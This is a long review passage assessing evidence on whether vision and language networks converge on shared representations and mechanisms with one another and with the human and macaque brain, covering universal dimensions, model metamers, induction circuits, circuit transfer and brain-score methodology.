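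But the training task did matter in one controlled set of 25 networks, which had the same architecture and were trained on the same indoor scenes for different tasks. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on three-dimensional structure and then those trained on flat image properties, with noise removal last. The type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation among these networks.

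That result weakens the general conclusion that no single design choice explains universality. All 25 networks scored low, with averages for different types of task between 0.05 and 0.12, against a median of 0.22 for the full set. Höfling and colleagues also found that networks from this family matched human brain scans worse than any others they tested. Training on narrow tasks or only on indoor scenes evidently makes a difference, so the other factors may seem unimportant only because the rest of the models learned from such broad collections of images. Some of the comparisons were also very small. One, with nine models, found no significant effect of the training goal, although the estimated effect was large.

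Mahner and colleagues also found that seven models with the same architecture and training goal, but different training data, had more similar universality scores than seven models picked at random. They reasonably take this as evidence that the choice of data matters little. The result also suggests that design matters, because if architecture, goal and size made no difference either, we would not expect these seven to be unusually similar.

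The link to biology is stronger. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted the activity of cells in macaque inferior temporal cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and people's judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted these judgments modestly better than the less universal half (42% versus 37%, where guessing would give 33%).

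The less universal dimensions also make up a large part of how each model arranges its images, whatever their function. Removing one changed a model's own table of similarities about as much, on average, as removing a universal one.

### Images that networks and people treat differently

The shared dimensions group photographs by kind of object, but networks and people may do this by different means. Image classifiers rely more on texture, while people rely more on shape. If we fill the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, a person sees a cat, but a network that relies on texture will tend to classify it as an elephant. In ordinary photographs, cats have both the shape and the texture of cats, so the two methods give the same groups. Landau and Keren raised this difficulty about similarity scores.

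A more general test uses *model metamers*, which are images that a network can't tell apart from a given photograph. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them by recording a network's activity at one stage in response to a photograph. They then adjusted the pixels of random noise, without changing the network's weights, until the noise produced almost the same activity. All later stages then receive almost the same input, so the network gives the altered noise the same label as the photograph. If people ignore the same things as the network, they should also recognise in the altered noise whatever the photograph shows, such as a dog.

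People sorted the images into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers from a network's early stages, but did worse with each later stage and were close to guessing by the last ones. Many of the last-stage metamers looked like noise. Recognition declined in the same way for all ten standard vision networks, including the two that then ranked highest on a leaderboard for predicting brain activity, as well as for networks trained without labels and two networks that recognise spoken words. Changes to training or architecture made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural images.

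Other networks often failed to recognise these images too, and the metamers they did recognise were generally the ones that people could. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has learned to ignore things that its task didn't require it to ignore. These idiosyncrasies resemble the many unshared dimensions in Chen and Bonner's study, but here they affect which images a network treats as the same object.

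A defender of convergence could reply that nobody trained these networks on noise. A task that covers only photographs doesn't constrain what a network does with other inputs, so two systems could agree on every photograph and still differ greatly on everything else. This is a fair reply to the charge that the task forces nothing, but it also means that the network and the animal have different tasks, since an animal has to cope with whatever it meets.

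### Better classifiers and worse models of the brain

For several years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted brain activity better, which seemed to support convergence. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) shows that this trend has reversed. Among the best-fitting networks, predictions of activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex improved until accuracy on ImageNet reached about 70%, when the networks explained roughly half of the variation. As accuracy rose further, the predictions got worse.

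They found the same reversal with other recordings and hundreds of networks, 111 of which matched human accuracy. EVA-02, a 2023 network that surpasses human accuracy, predicted the recordings no better than a small network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, accuracy and training set size were both related to how well a network predicted the recordings. Among the more accurate ones, none of the design choices the researchers examined could explain the differences.

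Linsley and colleagues attribute this to the newer networks using different evidence. In an online game, people marked the parts of photographs that helped them recognise an object. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. Here too, agreement first rose and then fell, because highly accurate networks increasingly relied on things such as background textures and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to depend on the parts that people had marked, the networks also became better at predicting the macaque recordings. The divergence is therefore not unavoidable in artificial networks.

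This is a problem for the contravariance principle. Reaching 90% accuracy is harder than reaching 70% in Cao and Yamins' sense, because every network that reaches 90% also reaches 70%. Höfling and colleagues suggest that the early improvement may have come from general-purpose representations suited to the statistics of natural images, and that networks may be able to build on these in several ways to do the harder part of the task. Another possibility is that the last few per cent of accuracy on ImageNet depends on knowledge of how the dataset was made, which no animal needs.

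In Höfling and colleagues' comparison of networks with scans of people watching videos, the best overall scores went to V-JEPA 2, a recent family of large networks trained on video without labels. But these networks did badly on a stricter test, *alignment pattern analysis*, which extends the NeuroAI Turing test by comparing a layer with many brain areas at once. For example, V1 in one person's brain might match V1, V4 and inferior temporal cortex in another's with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A network layer that scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 on these areas matches V1 just as well, but it relates differently to the other two areas, and the correlation between the two lists of scores is zero.

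For several areas, especially early ones, the patterns found in people also resembled the physical connections between brain areas, measured in 1,065 other people. No network matched a human brain as closely as human brains matched each other. Still, *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) used similarities between people and networks to trace routes through the cortex. One of these routes runs towards the side and top of the brain and responds to living things and social scenes. Networks seem to share the broad outline of how the brain transforms visual information, but not the exact relations between its areas.

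### How the three views explain the shared core

Chen and Bonner found that networks share a few dimensions, but that many more are specific to one network or a few. Mahner and colleagues found many that recur across models, though none that recurs perfectly. Defenders of the contravariance principle can explain the unshared dimensions if the task doesn't require them. Chen and Bonner suggest that some may be left over from the random starting weights. But the task would then need few of the axes in each layer, so Yamins and Nayebi's theorem would guarantee very little agreement between real networks. Researchers could test whether the task requires the unshared dimensions by removing them from a network and measuring its accuracy. If accuracy stayed about the same, the principle could still be true, but it would apply to only a small part of each network. If accuracy fell sharply, networks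 would be doing the same difficult task in substantially different ways.

The Platonic hypothesis fits the shared core well. Brains and networks with different goals share dimensions that correspond to kinds of object. Huh and colleagues expected this because brains and networks both have to extract the structure underlying what they see. They also cite a proposal that networks resemble brains because their representations are general rather than specific to a task. The hypothesis also predicts that shared dimensions become more common as models improve, which fits the evidence less well. Mahner and colleagues found no relation to accuracy or size, and Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate networks had become less similar to the brain.

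The Umwelt hypothesis explains why indoor scenes and narrow tasks produce less universal dimensions, and why networks and people differ most over things that people handle. It can also explain the core, since almost all these networks learned from pictures that people chose to take. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models lean towards tasks that people find useful. The two-part cells are especially interesting because mice are outside that human cluster, although mice and people both need to tell where one object ends and another begins. The hypothesis is less able to explain why most dimensions were unshared among Chen and Bonner's 20 networks, which differed only in their random starts.

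## Whether different language models use the same mechanisms

Nobody knows the full algorithm a language model uses to predict text, so most studies of whether different models work alike use a small task with one right answer. Researchers then look for the parts of each model that produce that answer.

### Continuing a repeated sequence

If a text mentions someone called Orla Venn and "Orla" appears again a page later, a language model will usually predict "Venn" next. Transformers do this with an *induction circuit*, which combines two kinds of attention head. Each layer has several heads, and at each word, a head copies information from earlier words, mainly those to which it gives large weights.

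The model has to find the word that followed the first "Orla", but at first the position of "Venn" holds no information about the word before it. A *previous-token head* copies information about "Orla" to that position. In a later layer, an *induction head* at the second "Orla" gives most weight to positions that now carry the information "preceded by Orla". It copies "Venn" from there and raises the score of "Venn" as the next word.

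Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, gives a reason to expect this circuit in many models: every language model has to predict the next word, and keeping track of earlier sequences helps. Trott also lists ways two models' circuits can correspond. Their parts may do the same job, form at the same stage of training, sit at the same depth, connect to one another in the same way, or have similar weights.

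Trott tested when and at what depth attention to the previous word develops in Pythia models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starts. Strong attention to the previous word appeared after about 1,000 training steps whatever the random start, and somewhat earlier in larger models. The depth of the attention heads responsible varied more. But all these models had the same general design and training text, so their consistent timing could have causes other than the task.

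### Matching features between a transformer and Mamba

A stricter test compares models with different architectures. Mamba is a type of language model without attention heads. It processes a text in order and updates a running summary, called its *state*, at each word. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared a small Mamba model with a Pythia transformer of similar size, both trained on the same text.

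The two designs have no obviously corresponding units, so the researchers compared features instead. They trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of each model, with 24,576 features per layer, and ran both models on a million word fragments. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature, in any layer, whose activity correlated most strongly with its own.

With so many candidates, some features will match by chance, and two autoencoders can learn different features even from the same model. The researchers therefore ran three other comparisons:

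| What Pythia's features were matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders trained on the same model | 0.806 |
| Pythia trained from a different random start | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random autoencoders | Below 0.2 |

Retraining Pythia from a new start lowered the average by 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowered it by only another 0.044. More than 60% of the features matched about as well in Mamba as in the retrained Pythia. Matched features tended to lie at the same relative depth in the two models. Matching single units instead gave an average of only 0.291.

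Most of the closest matches are simple features, such as those that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Features for broader themes often correlate less well, even when they seem to have the same meaning, because they respond more strongly to different examples. Wang and colleagues therefore couldn't identify any feature as unique to one architecture. Their result is strong evidence that many features don't depend on attention, but the shared training text could explain the matches.

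Models might also arrange their features in similar ways. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features between transformers by correlated activity, then compared the distances among one model's features with the distances among their partners. Similarity was high in the middle layers compared with randomly paired features. But they had first removed pairs that responded mainly to text such as punctuation and spaces, and pairs that shared no keyword in the examples that activated them most strongly. This raised the scores, so the result describes only the features that already match well.

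### An induction circuit without attention heads

Mamba can also continue a repeated sequence. To find out how, Wang and colleagues replaced parts of its activity with activity from an altered text and measured the effect on the predicted word. Replacing the state in the 17th of its 24 layers had the largest effect.

A transformer links "Orla" and "Venn" at the position of "Venn", while Mamba links them one word later. At that later position, a short filter, which mixes each word with the few before it, combines "Orla" and "Venn", and the model writes the pair into its state. When "Orla" appears again, the model retrieves "Venn" from the state. Mamba could in principle store the pair without this delay, and the researchers don't know why it doesn't.

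Wang and colleagues conclude that both models use the same induction algorithm, although their comparison is qualitative. At this level of description, the task itself seems to require the algorithm, since it is hard to see how any system could continue an unfamiliar sequence without some record of what followed what. But this description nearly restates the task, and the architectures differ in details that the task leaves open, such as where the link forms.

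### Working out who receives an object

The next word in "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a ball to" should be "Anna". Sun and Toneva found little agreement between GPT-2 and Pythia models on this kind of sentence. Researchers first mapped a circuit for the task in GPT-2 Small. It includes *name-mover heads*, which at the end of the sentence give weight to the right name, and *S-inhibition heads*, which give weight to the repeated name and lower its score.

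In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) looked for these heads in three models that each use about a billion parameters per word. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different text. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each word through only 8 of 64 alternative components in a layer. Each model scored the right name above the wrong one on at least 99.6% of 500 sentences.

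Xu then switched off one kind of head at a time by replacing its output with its average over the sentences. The table shows how often the right name was the model's top prediction, and how many percentage points this changed:

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads working | 90% | 88% | 59% |
| Previous-token heads off | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads off | −1 | −3 | −1 |
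| Name-mover heads off | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads off | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The models perform the same task, but a different kind of head matters most in each. In OLMo and OLMoE, switching off random heads in the same layers had a much smaller average effect than switching off the most important kind. Switching off the kind that matters most in Pythia slightly improved OLMo's accuracy.

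The contrast is less sharp on other measures. In OLMoE, switching off the S-inhibition heads barely changed the top prediction, but it cut the right name's average score advantage over the wrong name from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore contribute in all three models. Pythia also seems to have a second way of getting the answer. When Xu switched off its name-mover and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell to 38% and the wrong name scored higher on average.

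The 26-point rise in OLMoE's accuracy is misleading too. OLMoE almost never scores the wrong name above the right one, so nearly all its errors are words that aren't names. Switching off the previous-token heads must have raised accuracy mainly by making those words less likely.

Xu tested three more tasks and reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same most important kind of head with the same size of effect. This strict definition of agreement counts OLMo and OLMoE as different on texts such as "Anna lives in Paris. Paul lives in Rome. Anna lives in", although both depended most on previous-token heads. OLMo lost 32 points without them and OLMoE lost 38. Xu also studied only one training run of each model, so the most important kind of head might change with a different random start. The experiment is good evidence that a circuit map from one model can mislead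 us about another, but weaker evidence that the models use different algorithms.

### Different mechanisms within one model

Even a single model may use more than one mechanism for a task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of four tasks and searched for a separate circuit for each. Some variants of the two-name task had three people instead of two, or used letters instead of names.

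The researchers identified the 5% of connections that contributed most to a variant, then disrupted the rest. A circuit scores 1 if it alone preserves the model's preference for the right answer and 0 if it does no better than a model with every connection disrupted. They then tested each circuit on related variants, using GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
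|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Add two numbers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Recall which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Work out who receives an object | 3 | 14 | 4 |

The induction task again shows the most agreement. In the box task, the model answers questions about a list such as "the key is in box D, the rose is in box C". In one of the larger models, the circuit for the first object in the list scored 0.93 on questions about that object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

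Transfer in only one direction doesn't require two separate mechanisms, because a harder variant might use the easier variant's mechanism plus extra steps. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms, but they are only 5% of the total.

Rai and colleagues also found that a successful circuit can combine several mechanisms. A circuit found using a mixture of addition and box questions scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, worse than disrupting every connection. Researchers who treated the mixture as one task might have concluded that it had one mechanism.

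### Different circuits for one mechanism

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take one mechanism for two. Circuit searches usually test connections by removing them, and keep those whose removal noticeably changes the output. If two routes carry the same information, the search can remove either one, and small differences between inputs may determine which. Two searches could then return different circuits for the same mechanism.

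Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The rule was the same in all five conditions, but four drew their words from different frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, and the fifth mixed the bands. The researchers searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

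Most of the difference between the circuits came from the search. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of the connections that appeared in either, while two circuits from the same band shared only 39%.

The circuits also worked on one another's inputs. The researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions, then added those found for only one band. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. When the researchers copied activity in these models from a sentence in one band into a sentence in another, the output followed the source sentence at least 94% of the time.

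These tests could miss real differences, so the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, one requiring copying and the other a memorised answer. The tests detected the difference. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those for copying.

The reply is therefore a sound objection to inferring different mechanisms from different circuit diagrams alone. It doesn't answer Xu, because Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits only within each model and varied only how common the words were. It also doesn't contradict Rai and colleagues, who changed sentence structure and also found that circuits for repeated sequences transfer. Together, the studies suggest that each model uses one mechanism for copying but may use several for the two-name task.

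### Grammar in different languages

If the task shapes the mechanism, languages with similar grammar should share more mechanisms. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four models and 15 languages. The three constructions tested were agreement in number ("The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are"), the choice between "he" and "she", and questions inside sentences ("I know what she saw").

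For each construction and language, they searched for a single direction in the model's activity that controls the choice. Let b be the activity for the sentence about one man, s the activity for the sentence about several men, and a the direction, with length 1. The intervention replaces b with

b + (s·a − b·a)a

This gives b the same value as s along the direction a and leaves the rest of b unchanged. If a encodes grammatical number, the model should switch from "is" to "are". The researchers then applied the direction learned from English to Italian, Russian and other languages. A single direction is also much less flexible than the non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues found could fit almost any algorithm.

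In all four models, the directions for all three constructions transferred between languages, but much less well to unrelated word pairs or to the other constructions. Languages with more similar grammar shared more at all nine sentence positions the researchers analysed. Shared language family was a less reliable guide. Model size on its own had no significant effect, and in the one model with public training data, the amount of text in a language explained little for two of the three constructions.

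This result fits the idea that similar tasks produce similar mechanisms, but it doesn't isolate grammar as the cause. Languages with similar grammar also tend to share related words and word fragments, and Boguraev and colleagues didn't have enough data to separate these influences. A direction that controls grammatical number is only one part of the mechanism for agreement. Each model also learned all its languages with one set of weights, so reusing a mechanism across languages could save capacity. That saving wouldn't lead two models trained separately on English and Italian to develop the same mechanism.

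### Separating task, programming language and model

In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) varied the model and the programming language separately. The study used two models trained to write code, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, and two languages, Python and Rust. Programming languages suit this kind of study because their grammar provides a fixed list of constructs, such as loops and commands that import other code. Wilam examined 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust.

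For each construct, Wilam wrote prompts that used it properly and others in which its keyword appeared only as a word, for example in a comment. If A is the set of units active in all the proper uses, and B is the set active in all the others, the *concept fraction* is

(number of units in A but not in B) / (number of units in A)

If 100 units are active whenever a program contains a "for" loop, and 80 of them are also active whenever "for" is only a word, excluding those 80 leaves a fraction of 0.2.

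The same constructs tended to have high fractions in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the processing happened in different places, with fractions peaking around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and in layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. Each model's peak stayed in roughly the same place for both languages. In both models, average fractions were two to three times higher in Rust than in Python. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes the role of a keyword less ambiguous.

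Wilam concludes that the task determines which constructs get their own circuitry, while the model determines where that circuitry sits and how it builds up. The first half goes beyond the evidence, because anything the two models share, including similar training code, could explain their agreement. The difference in depth is also hard to interpret. Wilam counted a unit as active if its value passed the same fixed threshold in both models, so some of the difference could come from the overall scale of their activity. For 24 Python constructs, Wilam also trained simple classifiers on Qwen's activity to tell proper uses of the construct from prompts that only contained its keyword. The classifiers were at least 97.6% accurate at every layer, so the information that separates the two isn't confined to the layers where the fraction peaks.

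The causal evidence covers only Qwen and Python. In the main results, switching off the units specific to a construct clearly impaired Qwen's handling of four of the seven constructs, compared with switching off the same number of random units. Two others showed small effects, and one failed the test. Wilam acknowledges that a third model is needed to test whether the pattern is general.

### Similar representations and different reasoning

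These studies concern small, well-defined tasks, but *Convergence Without Understanding* used 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. It reports that the 14 models in its main comparison, which come from eight families, represent problems similarly but reason about them differently.

The study divides each model at the layer where a simple classifier can first predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models are therefore much more similar while processing the question than while preparing the answer.

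This doesn't establish that they reason differently. The recordings come from the last word of the problem, when the later layers are preparing the first word of the answer. Models could differ there because they begin their answers differently or divide text into different fragments. In mathematics problems, much of the reasoning may also happen while the model writes its answer, which these recordings don't cover.

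The study also tested whether models share information about their own correctness. A classifier trained on one model's activity was right 66% of the time when predicting whether another model would answer correctly. But always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so there was little shared information to remove. Removing it changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the test.

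In the control, untrained models with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, we would expect training to make models more alike. But averages for trained models elsewhere in the same study range from 0.83 to 0.90, so the size of the difference seems to depend on how the comparison is made. The control also doesn't measure how much the models' mechanisms have in common, because an untrained model has no mechanism for solving the problems.

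The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). This doesn't count against the contravariance principle, which concerns only systems that solve the task, because models can fail in the same way for many reasons. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The study's explanation is that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. The explanation came after the result, but researchers could test it on formal logic, where successful models should also be more alike than unsuccessful ones.

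## Whether language models and the human brain share computations

Most comparisons between language models and the human brain use encoding models, because researchers can rarely intervene on a person's brain. People read or listen to a text, and the encoding model, a regression, predicts their brain activity from a language model's activity on the same text. The *brain score* is the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity on new text.

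In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues measured how well 43 language models predicted activity in the brain's language areas, and gave each model a "brain score". The best model, GPT-2 XL, explained all the variation in one dataset that could be explained given the noise in the recordings. Models that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores, which the researchers took as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language. Transformers with random weights also did surprisingly well, and the researchers suggested that the architecture itself might make computations more brain-like.

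### What the early scores measured

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the three datasets behind these results. In the first, ten people read short passages in a scanner. In the second, five people read 52 sentences while electrodes recorded their brain activity. In the third, five people listened to eight stories in a scanner.

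The main problem was that the 2021 study assigned samples to training and testing at random, so the regression often trained on some sentences from a passage and was tested on others from the same passage. Recordings made close together tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A regression can exploit this if a model's activity is also similar for neighbouring sentences.

To find out how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contains no information about language. Its activity is similar for sentences close together in a passage and unrelated for sentences from different passages. With the random division, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reported that the language-free model scored about 100 times as high as GPT-2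 XL on the stories. When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages for testing, the language-free model's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's fell but stayed above zero.

They then tested whether simple properties of the text could explain what was left. Their baseline used only the position of each word or sentence in the text and the number of words in each sample. For the passages, they added GloVe, a set of *static embeddings*, which represent a word by the same list of numbers in every context.

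| Dataset | Share of GPT-2 XL's fit explained by the language-free model (random division) | Share explained by the simple baseline (whole texts held out) | Recording sites where GPT-2 XL improved on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Over 80% | Over 85% | 3.4% |
| Sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% | 4.7% |
| Stories | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | None |

Position and word rate alone explained more than 98% of untrained GPT-2 XL's fit to brain data, so that fit is no reason to think the transformer architecture is brain-like.

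In the sentence dataset, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning. Position may therefore partly stand in for comprehension, so these figures don't show that the brain responds only to position. GloVe also contains information about word meaning, although position and word rate explained about 55% of its fit. The random division isn't typical of the field, since Hadidi and colleagues found it in only one of 28 studies that used other recordings.

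*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) defends the link between models and brains against some related doubts. The correlations remained when the models' activity was reduced to fewer dimensions, so they weren't just a result of giving the regression too many units. They were also specific to models trained on human language. But they depended heavily on information about position, which makes it hard to say how much of the fit comes from the content of the text.

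### Next-word prediction as an explanation

The link between next-word prediction and brain scores also depended on the random division. When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole texts, static embeddings still scored lower than the other models, but among the others, better predictors did not reliably fit the brain better. Studies with longer stories and more data often find a link, but a model that predicts words well usually represents many other things well too, so the link wouldn't show that prediction is what the model and the brain have in common.

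Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, tried to separate these influences. In one comparison, they scrambled the order of the words in the model's input. This preserves the information in each word, so any fall in the brain score must come from worse next-word prediction or from the loss of something else, such as the meaning of whole phrases. Some of the fit in language regions remained after they controlled for both individual words and next-word prediction.

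In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) made a more detailed comparison, using brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and five language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They calculated how much each word in the preceding text contributed to the prediction of brain activity and how much to the model's prediction of the next word.

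The two sets of important words overlapped only a little, though more than expected by chance. Next-word prediction relied more on grammar and on the most recent and earliest words. Predicting brain activity relied more on meaning and on the story's characters and actions, and drew on a wider stretch of recent text. The pattern was the same in transformers, Mamba and a hybrid of the two. Some of the difference may come from the scanner, which took one measurement for every four words and so could easily miss the brain's brief responses to grammar.

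Other evidence for prediction in the brain comes from activity just before a word begins, which researchers can partly predict from a model's representation of that word. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues reanalysed earlier recordings in *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2026) and argue that this result doesn't show that the brain activates words in advance. The journal's reviewers found the challenge valuable but called the evidence for it incomplete.

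### Successive layers and successive moments

Going through similar stages in the same order would be a better sign that the model and the brain share computations. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) tested this with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields quickly enough to follow the response to a single word. Three people each listened to ten hours of audiobooks, and 22 language models processed the same text.

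The researchers chose nine layers of each model, evenly spaced from near the input to near the output. For each moment before and after a word began, they used a regression to predict each layer's activity from the brain recording, and noted when the prediction was best. The *temporal score* is the correlation between a layer's depth and the time when its activity was best predicted.

Deeper layers matched later brain responses. With peak times averaged over nine models, the temporal score was 0.99. GPT-2 XL, the oldest of the nine, had the lowest individual score, 0.85. Mamba and another recurrent model showed the same order, but untrained models didn't.

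The order depended on model size and the amount of context. In the Pythia family, the temporal score rose from 0.44 (not statistically significant) in a model with 14 million parameters to 0.96 in one with 12 billion. In a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters, it rose from 0.19 with each word presented alone to 0.93 with 1,000 words of context. The score grew considerably more slowly after about 50 words of context, and it was only slightly higher in a model with 70 billion parameters than in the one with 3 billion.

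Raugel and colleagues conclude that language models and the brain share a "computational path". The match in order is striking, but the temporal score is not enough to support that conclusion. The score is a correlation, which does not depend on scale, so nine evenly spaced peaks in the right order would score 1 whether they were spread over 20 milliseconds or half a second.

The order could also arise without shared steps. The deeper layers of a next-word predictor probably carry more information about the next word. A listener hears that word a fraction of a second later, so the deeper layers could match later brain activity even if the brain processed each word in a completely different way. This would help explain why BERT and RoBERTa, which use the words on both sides and aren't trained to predict the next one, had much lower temporal scores.

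Raugel and colleagues tested whether predictability matters, and found the order for both the most expected words (0.92) and the most surprising ones (0.83). But they sorted the words by how predictable each one was, not by how much information the model's activity contained about the following word. A more direct test would remove that information and see whether the order remained.

### The same story in three languages

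In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked for a match between a model's layers and places in the brain. They used scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Each audiobook was in nine parts of about ten minutes. They trained the regression on eight parts and used it to predict the ninth, which avoids the problem with the early scores. The main model was a multilingual version of BERT.

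The model predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages, including regions outside the classic language areas. The scores were reliable but very small. The highest average correlation across a large network of brain regions was 0.038.

Yang and colleagues then tested four possible reasons for the fit. One was that the model's layers correspond to stages of processing in the cortex. If so, early layers should best predict regions that process sound, and deeper layers should best predict regions that combine meanings over longer stretches. No such progression held across languages. Most pairs of layers predicted most of the 416 regions about equally well, even though the layers' representations, as measured by CKA, changed steadily with depth.

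Another possible reason was the model's use of context. FastText, a set of static embeddings, predicted brain activity as well as BERT or better in all three languages. Because the two models were trained separately and differ in many ways, the researchers also compared BERT's last layer with its own initial representations of the words. In 46 regions, the last layer explained some activity that the initial representations couldn't, and the reverse was true in none. Context therefore adds some predictive power, but not enough to give BERT a general advantage over FastText.

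The remaining candidates were prediction and compression. To test prediction, Yang and colleagues measured *surprisal*, which is how unexpected the correct word is when predicted from a given layer. It fell steadily with depth. To test compression, they estimated how many independent directions a layer's activity varies in, and this number peaked at the tenth of BERT's 12 layers. Neither measure changed across layers the way brain scores did, so neither explains which layers fit best, but the brain may still predict words or compress information.

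This contradicts the MEG result less directly than it seems to. The scans are too slow to separate the stages of the response to one word, and BERT received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average. Raugel and colleagues found a weak order in models of BERT's type and in models with little context, so this experiment was unlikely to detect one. However, Yang and colleagues repeated the English analysis with GPT-2 and Mistral, which process text from left to right. Mistral's layers differed more clearly, but only in some regions, and neither model showed a simple progression through the cortex.

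### Whether models fit the brain through what they share

In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini and colleagues tested whether models resemble the brain because they all converge on the same representations. They developed a way to select sentences that different models represent similarly and others that they represent differently, then compared how well the models fitted people's brain responses to each set. As predicted, the models fitted better for the sentences they represented similarly, and the same was true for images. If each model's fit came from features of its own, it shouldn't depend on whether the models agree.

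This is good evidence that the fit depends on something the models share. The comparison uses the same models on both sets of sentences, so differences in size or architecture can't explain the result. But the two sets may also differ in other ways, and Hosseini and colleagues looked for features that distinguish them. For example, if models agree mostly about sentences with a clear topic, the models and the brain may share little more than a response to the topic.

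The Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests testing whether the factors that should make models converge also improve their fit to the brain. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies with this question in mind. Several found that larger models had higher brain scores, and one found that the scores grew with the logarithm of model size. But when another study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Some of the apparent benefit of scale may therefore come from giving the regression more units to use as predictors.

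The evidence on training for many tasks is also mixed. In a comparison of 25 models, those trained to follow a wide range of instructions had brain scores 6% higher on average, but a study that controlled for model size found no significant benefit. Hadidi and colleagues also list the 25-model comparison among the studies that divided their data at random. The same problem affects a finding that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, fit the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.

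López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the hypothesis. That seems to overstate the evidence, since the results for size and range of tasks weaken when researchers control for simpler explanations.

### A stricter set of tests

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, argues that a high brain score alone is not enough to establish alignment, and proposes a battery of four tests called L-PACT:

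- The predictive test requires a model to beat both a simple baseline and the best of several controls, such as random activity that drifts at the same rate or the model's own activity shifted in time.
- The relational test requires the model's pattern of fit across brain sites to resemble the way those sites relate to one another.
- The causal test removes a property such as surprisal from the model's activity. Prediction should get worse mainly for the brain responses linked to that property. (Nobody intervenes on the brain itself.)
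- The reliability test compares the model's scores with how well brain recordings agree with one another.

Jia applied the tests to three sets of recordings and six fairly small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Many comparisons looked positive before the full controls, but none passed:

| Test | Looked positive by a looser standard | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 196 of 414 beat the simple baseline | 0 |
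| Relational | 1,224 of 2,304 showed some similarity | 0 |
| Causal | 2,710 of 4,320 got worse after the removal | 0 |
| Reliability | 809 reached a quarter of the ceiling | 0 |

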